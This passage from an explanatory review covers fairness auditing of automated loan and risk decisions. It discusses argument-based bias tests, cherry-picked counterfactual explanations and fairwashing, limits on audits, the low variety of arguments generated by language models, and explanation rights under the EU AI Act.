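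They add that the 77 cases agree with earlier research on COMPAS. This is some support, but the 2016 finding was about wrong predictions, while ABIDE compares rates of good outcomes, regardless of whether the predictions were right.

Chance could also explain some flags. Suppose a classifier has the same underlying success rate of 0.5 for two groups, and a neighbourhood contains 40 people from one and 60 from the other. A gap of at least 0.10 against the smaller group would still appear about one time in six. ABIDE flagged 13 people for bias against the married and 18 for bias against the single in ChatGPT-4o's predictions of which bank customers would take out a savings product. This pattern could come from random gaps or from a model that favours different groups in different neighbourhoods.

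Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT-4o results reveal biases in the model itself. But a gap between neighbours does not establish that race caused it, because neighbours can also differ in other ways, such as their number of previous offences. A more direct test would change only the race in each description, as in the search for biases that language models do not mention.

### A planted racial bias and a contrastive question

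Yin and colleagues also used the COMPAS data, in which defendants are labeled low, medium or high risk, but they added the bias themselves. They relabeled about 70% of low-risk African-American defendants as medium risk and about 70% of medium-risk ones as high risk. They then trained a small neural network on the altered labels and translated it into an argument graph.

For one African-American defendant, the network predicted medium risk. Race had the smallest influence of the eight input features (−0.02) when the question was "why medium?", but the largest (0.28) when it was "why medium rather than low?". This is probably because the planted bias pushes people from low to medium and from medium to high, so its effects on the medium score nearly cancel out. An ordinary explanation could therefore be faithful to the medium score and still show no sign of the bias.

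Across 141 such defendants, the contrastive question raised the average rank of race among the eight features from 5.16 to 2.62. All of their predictions had changed from medium to low when the researchers changed only their race, so a simpler test had already exposed the bias. The contrastive explanation helps to describe a known bias, but the experiment doesn't show that it would find an unknown one. Unlike ABIDE, it also needs access to the inside of the network.

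### When a gap is not discrimination

A gap in success rates may have a legitimate cause. The 40 women in the loan example might have missed more payments than the 60 men, because neighbours are similar but not identical. Members of a larger neighbourhood can differ more, and Waller and colleagues note that adding neighbours makes the comparison more like one between whole groups.

ABIDE has no critical question about whether the neighbours are similar enough. The size question favours large neighbourhoods, so an auditor can satisfy it by including people who have less and less in common with the applicant. A fourth question, with an objection that gets stronger as the average distance between neighbours grows, would fit easily into the graph.

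The reverse problem arises when similarity is based on features that act as proxies for race or sex. In a segregated city, a bank that matches applicants by postcode will mostly compare people of the same race. A neighbourhood with 95 people from the protected group and 5 others has an entropy of 0.29, which gives a mixture objection of 0.68 when β is 0.9. That would cancel a gap between success rates of 0.30 and 0.60. ABIDE may therefore find no bias where postcode is the best proxy for race.

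Alvarez and Ruggieri use a simulated bank to show how much this can matter. The bank's classifier uses only salary and account balance, but in the simulation being a woman lowers both. One woman it rejects has a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. According to the simulation's causal model, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852 if she were a man.

They compared two ways of testing for discrimination against each of the 1,712 women. Ordinary matching, which resembles ABIDE's approach, compares the 15 women most similar to her with the 15 men most similar to her. Counterfactual matching uses the same 15 women, but chooses the 15 men most similar to the man she would have been. Ordinary matching flagged 55 women, and counterfactual matching flagged those 55 and another 233.

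For the 233, the classifier had refused, on average, 92% of the similar women and 99% of the men with similar finances, so ordinary matching showed no sign of bias against women. But the classifier had refused only 5% of the men in the counterfactual comparison.

Whether those 233 cases are discrimination depends partly on what one expects of a bank. The bank treated men and women with the same finances alike, and the lower salaries arose elsewhere. But EU law also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Counterfactual matching also needs a causal model of how sex affects salary. In a simulation the researchers know the true model, but in a real case the parties would have to agree on one, and Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there is no ground truth to settle which model is right. They describe every case their method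 finds as *prima facie* discrimination, meaning evidence that someone still has to argue in court.

### Who sets the thresholds

An auditor using ABIDE chooses the similarity measure, the neighbourhood sizes, the thresholds for size and mixture, and the scoring rule. The rule against gaps stops the auditor from picking individual neighbours, but the auditor can still choose which features count towards similarity. In the loan example, requiring a neighbourhood of 200 people instead of 125 removed the finding of disadvantage.

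Alvarez and Ruggieri account for sample size with a confidence interval, which reflects how much a gap could vary by chance. In the loan example, the usual one-sided 95% interval runs from 0.14 upwards, so the gap is statistically significant, but the auditor who wants 200 people would dismiss the same evidence. Confidence intervals also depend on the chosen significance level. At the usual 5%, an auditor who tests 1,000 people could expect up to about 50 false alarms.

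They expect courts or technical requirements to determine such settings, and mention that legal tests of this kind commonly use groups of 30. If an auditor wanted 125 people, a neighbourhood of 30 women and 30 men would receive a size objection of 0.52, which under DF-QuAD would cancel a gap between success rates of 0.30 and 0.60. A bank that audits itself could clear its classifier by raising the size threshold alone after seeing the results, unless a court or regulator fixes the threshold beforehand.

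## How the choice of explanation can hide or add bias

Alice applies for a loan and the bank refuses. When she asks why, Bob at the bank tells her that it would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. This is true, and she gets the loan two years later, after a pay rise. But Bob could also have truthfully told her that the bank would have accepted her if she had been a man.

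*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses this story to show how a provider can mislead someone without lying. Both of Bob's explanations are *counterfactual*, meaning that each describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Most decisions have many such explanations. Bob had said he preferred those with the fewest changes, so by his own standard he should have told Alice about her gender.

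*Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation*, by Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi, defines manipulation to include correct explanations that serve a different goal from the one the user agreed to. Bob's answer would fit this definition because he wanted to protect the bank, while Alice wanted to know why it had refused her.

### What counts as cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to a procedure for choosing explanations. The procedure specifies a set of models F, a set of explanation methods A, and a utility function that scores each candidate explanation. If A_f(x) is the explanation that method A produces for model f and applicant x, the candidates are

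E(x) = { A_f(x) : f in F, A in A }.

The utility function ranks these candidates, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first.

The applicant in the worked example is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Each row of the table describes a hypothetical applicant whom the model would have accepted. The last two columns measure in two ways how far that applicant is from the real one.

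| Option | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

If the bank's rule is to change as few features as possible, option 1 ranks first and choosing any other option is cherry-picking. The distance measure also depends on the size of each change. It rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1, so changing gender or job type counts as 1 and an extra €1,000 counts as 0.1. Option 3 ranks first under this measure, and it doesn't mention gender.

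Both rules are standard, so the definition works only if the bank commits to one before it sees the candidates. An auditor who learns the rule afterwards can't tell whether the bank actually used it. Hinns and colleagues use the word *omittance* for leaving out or misreporting part of the real procedure.

A bank may also have a good reason never to mention gender. Applicants can't act on it, and explanations that name only things people can change give them more useful advice. But under that rule, no candidate explanation would mention gender, so no explanation could count as cherry-picked for leaving it out, however much gender affected the decision. Hinns and colleagues deliberately exclude the fairness of the procedure itself from their definition of cherry-picking. Alice needed both advice about her next application and evidence about how the bank had treated this one, and one counterfactual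 may not provide both.

### What an auditor can detect

Detection depends on how much of the procedure the auditor can see. Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access.

With *full procedural access*, the auditor has the code, the models, the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and the stated utility function, and can rerun everything to check whether each reported explanation ranks first. Hinns and colleagues tried this on census data, with a provider who secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated rule was to minimise distance, ten cases were enough to reveal the mismatch. When the rule was to change the fewest features, many candidates tied, and the first ten cases looked consistent. When the auditor checked 100 cases, 8 showed a mismatch.

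At that rate, an audit of ten people chosen at random would have about a 43% chance of finding nothing, while an audit of 50 would have less than a 2% chance. Even a perfect match shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanations. The provider may have tried other procedures without disclosing them.

With *partial procedural access*, an auditor lacks something, such as the random seeds or the model. The auditor might look for signs that the explanations are worse than they should be, such as changing more features than necessary. Hinns and colleagues ran a popular explanation method with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the explanations, with and without the sensitive features. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the runs that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average. This can happen because the method stops at the first explanation that works, so a narrower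 search sometimes finds a simpler one.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that cherry-picked explanations are statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. That is fair for a single run, which is usually all an auditor receives. But an auditor who could compare many runs might still detect a pattern, because if avoiding the sensitive features made no difference, each kind of explanation would come out ahead in about half the pairs.

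With *explanation-only access*, the auditor sees only the explanations, for example when refused applicants or journalists pool their letters. Detection is then practically impossible unless the auditor knows something about the model. Suppose the bank says that it uses a linear model that includes income. Extra income always pushes such a model's decision in the same direction, so if the bank tells some applicants that they needed to earn more and others that they needed to earn less, its account can't be true. Many retail banks do use simple linear scorecards, but Hinns and colleagues point out that this is mostly custom and no law requires it. The contradiction would also show only that the bank had misdescribed its system, not which explanation it had withheld.

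They therefore recommend restricting the provider's choices in advance. Banks could agree on a shared utility function, explanation method and set of random seeds, and report how much computing they used in the search. This would leave less room to choose among explanations, but someone would still have to decide whether explanations could mention gender.

### Fairwashing and the limits of audits

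*Fairwashing* means using explanations to make an unfair system look fair. One way to do this is to cherry-pick explanations that are each true of the model, as in Bob's case, but fairwashing can also involve explanations that are not true of the model.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys this research and argues that no explanation method that uses only a system's inputs and outputs can certify the system as fair. For any such method, some fair model and some unfair model would receive the same explanations. A result that shows no bias therefore can't rule out fairwashing, although the argument is only about what is possible and doesn't show that fairwashing is common.

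A system that passes such an audit could still be very unfair, and if the audit finds unfairness, the system is at least that unfair. Popoola and Sheppard call the result a "lower bound" on fairness, but their own argument implies that it is a lower bound on unfairness.

Auditors often receive a simple model that imitates a complex one. Hinns and colleagues describe a test for fairwashing that compares how closely the two models match for different groups. A much worse match for one group is a warning sign, but some difference is inevitable because no simple model is a perfect imitation. They also cite research concluding that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely.

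Audits of decisions have a related limit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, ask how much less fair a company's system could become after an audit while still agreeing with every decision that the auditor checked. They measure unfairness by the gap in success rates between two groups. In the worst case, the gap can grow by at least

(N − B) / s,

where B is the number of decisions the auditor checks, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap.

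Suppose a bank approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 0.10. Reversing any of the 200 refusals of men or the 250 approvals of women would widen the gap, so N is 450. After an audit of 100 decisions, the gap could still grow by 0.70. After an audit of 300, it could grow by 0.30. These figures apply when the auditor checks the best cases and the system can behave in any way on the rest. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with real classifiers, the gap grew by less than the formula allows. The gap could change less after larger audits, and after audits of cases near the boundary between approval and refusal instead of random cases.

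An auditor with access to the deployed model doesn't have to rely on the explanations. They can change only the gender in Alice's application and see whether the decision changes, or run an argument-based bias test on people similar to her. Popoola and Sheppard also recommend inspecting the model's weights, or using models simple enough for people to read directly.

Independent data also help, because anyone with a random sample of the bank's actual decisions would notice if the gap in the example grew from 0.10 to 0.80. Verma and colleagues cite research in which an auditor's private prior knowledge limited manipulation under certain conditions, but public knowledge did not. An auditor therefore has good reason to keep some data that the bank has never seen.

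### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others, even when nobody intends it. If a classifier's training data included few people like a particular applicant, its predictions for similar applicants may be erratic, and LIME's simple model may describe them badly. Two applicants could then receive explanations that seem equally confident, even though one is much less accurate.

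Popoola and Sheppard describe two measures of this difference, which Zhao, Wang and Derr proposed in 2023. Both start with a quality score for each explanation. One possible score hides the features that the explanation calls important and records how much worse the model's predictions become. The measures are

ΔREF = | share of good explanations in group 1 − share in group 0 |

ΔVEF = | average quality in group 1 − average quality in group 0 |,

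where a "good" explanation is one whose quality reaches some threshold.

ΔVEF and ΔREF can give different results. Suppose every man's explanation has a quality of 0.7, while half the women's score 0.9 and the other half 0.5. The averages are equal, so ΔVEF is 0, which suggests there is no bias. With a threshold of 0.8, half the women and none of the men have good explanations, so ΔREF is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, all the men and half the women do, so ΔREF is again 0.5, but now men have the advantage. An auditor needs to see each group's full range of scores as well as the summary figures.

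Popoola and Sheppard prefer a broader definition of fair explanations: among people who are the same in every relevant respect, explanations should not depend on group membership. One measure, EDiff, tests this by changing only the protected feature and comparing the explanations before and after. In their illustration, the bank approves two applicants who differ only in their group, but the explanations count debts more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other.

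This definition combines two problems that need different solutions. If the classifier weighs the applicants' debts differently, the contrasting explanations are accurate, and making them match would hide the bias. If it weighs their debts equally, the contrast comes from the explanation method. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that a new explanation method can't correct a difference inside the model. An auditor should therefore check how faithful the explanations are for each group before trying to make them more alike.

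The survey reports several examples of unequal quality:

- In healthcare predictions, explanations from SHAP and LIME were less faithful and less stable for minority patients.
- In image classification, heat maps of the regions that mattered were less precise for men than for women.
- In credit scoring, explanations went out of date faster for minority groups, so that following the advice no longer led to approval.

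These examples make the problem plausible, but the survey gives no figures for any of them, so the size of the differences is uncertain. The survey also describes at least one of its sources inconsistently: it presents a 2020 paper by Anders and colleagues first as an impossibility proof and later as a set of specific attacks.

An accurate explanation can still be less useful to some people than to others. Advice to earn €10,000 more is realistic for only some applicants, so researchers also compare how hard such advice is to follow, on average, for each group. According to Popoola and Sheppard, no existing measure assesses whether different groups can understand and challenge their explanations equally well.

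### The narrow range of generated arguments

An ArgLLM graph can contain only the arguments its language model generates. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, tested how well language models cover the range of human arguments. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. They had five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families, write 23,381 essays on the same questions.

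Another language model extracted each essay's main argument and supporting reasons, and judged which ones substantially overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs of main arguments, its judgments matched those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time. An argument counted as *unique* if no other argument in its group overlapped with it.

Larger groups have more chances of overlap, so Kim and colleagues calculated the rate for samples of equal size. If an argument overlaps with d of the n − 1 others in its group, the chance that a sample of m arguments includes it without a match is

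C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1),

given that the sample includes it, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If nine people write essays and two of them make the same argument, for example, each of those two has a 50% chance of being unique in a sample of five.

| Unique within the debate (%) | Human writers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3 | 3.4 |
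| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6 | 18.4 |
| Supporting reasons, *New York Times* | 41.0 | 9.1 |
| Supporting reasons, *Boston Review* | 42.2 | 16.3 |

The last two rows compare essays that share a main argument, so the models' lack of variety extends beyond reaching the same conclusion. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should maintain essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about how hygiene standards differ between cultures, or about purification rituals as a search for the sacred.

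The gap in main arguments is probably smaller in everyday use than in the table. Kim and colleagues sampled several essays from each model but compared only one representative argument per model, which leaves out any variety among that model's answers. The human writers were also invited, and an editor who commissions a debate has reason to choose people who disagree. Nine people chosen at random might repeat each other more.

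Asking for variety partly helped. When Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, between 45% and 82% of its main arguments were unique. A typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. The five models together covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. Many of the additional arguments did not match any argument from the human writers. They may still be good arguments, since the study measured variety and did not measure the quality of arguments.

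The models' supporting reasons also tended to be more general and more hedged, while people more often cited a particular case or a concrete solution. That difference could matter for loan decisions, although newspaper debates may be a poor guide to them. A model might well mention that irregular income increases risk, but miss that this applicant works at the same hotel every summer. If so, the graph would lack the kind of reason that most helps an unusual applicant.

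Using more models may not solve the problem. If five models produce the same objection, a bank might treat it as five independent opinions when it is closer to one opinion repeated. Automatic judges could make this worse. Kim and colleagues tested six judges, including models trained on human preferences, and all of them tended to favour essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones, though one of the differences was not significant. A system like ART, which scores arguments by having a model choose the more persuasive of two, might therefore give an argument a lower score because it is unusual.

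### Whether people notice unfairness

Even an explanation that includes the unfair reason protects nobody if the reader overlooks that reason. An explanation can also make a process *seem* fair. Popoola and Sheppard cite Lünich and Keller (2024), among others, for the finding that students rated simple decision trees as fairer than complex models when the decisions were equally biased. They also cite older research in which people were more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if they believed the process had been fair. A simple explanation might therefore make a refused applicant less likely to complain, even if the decision was unfair.

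Unfairness is harder to spot when it works through a proxy for race, such as postcode. People do seem to care whether a feature is a proxy. Popoola and Sheppard describe a 2018 study in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked members of the public which features a crime-prediction tool could fairly use. Participants distinguished features that reflect criminal behaviour from those that merely correlate with demographics. But judging a feature that a researcher has asked about is easier than noticing it in an explanation of a loan decision. The loan officer has to see the postcode, know how closely it tracks race in that city, and realise that this might be why it affected the decision.

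The explanation method can make bias harder to spot. When features are correlated, SHAP divides their contribution between them. For example, race and postcode might together contribute 0.4 towards a bank's refusal of a loan, which SHAP could split into 0.2 each. Missed payments, at 0.3, would then appear to be the main reason. If the bank had removed race from the model, a loan officer reading the explanation would see postcode but not race, and might be reassured.

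One remedy would be to show, next to each feature, how well that feature predicts race or sex in the bank's own records. The officer would then have the missing fact, but would still have to read the explanation carefully, which many of Spillner and colleagues' participants did not do.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR covers decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the GDPR allows such a decision, the person affected can generally ask for a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the outcome. The article sets no standard for what an explanation must contain, but these rights are hard to use without an explanation. Alice, for example, could not contest the role of her gender in the decision if Bob never mentioned it.

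Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III, which lists the relevant systems, includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the right can cover a decision by a loan officer who takes a system's advice.

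Bob's first explanation was clear, and Alice found it useful. But if changing her gender alone would have reversed the decision, gender was surely one of its main elements, so the explanation should fail the test in Article 86. This is hard to prove because the article doesn't prescribe a method for choosing explanations, and Alice can't tell from Bob's answer what he left out.

It is unclear whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, because the right depends on the system being high-risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application, and Article 86 has no separate date. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, along with the main requirements for them, until 2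 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that these rules would otherwise have applied from August 2026.

Under the amended Act, the rules will cover a high-risk system already in use on the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that introduces a loan classifier before December 2027 and doesn't change its design might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

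The amending regulation also makes it easier to look for bias without relying on individual explanations. It widens the legal basis for processing sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. That basis, which previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, now extends to organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems. The processing must be exceptional and strictly necessary. A bank that meets these conditions could check whether its postcode feature disadvantages an ethnic group, which no single applicant could establish from a letter.
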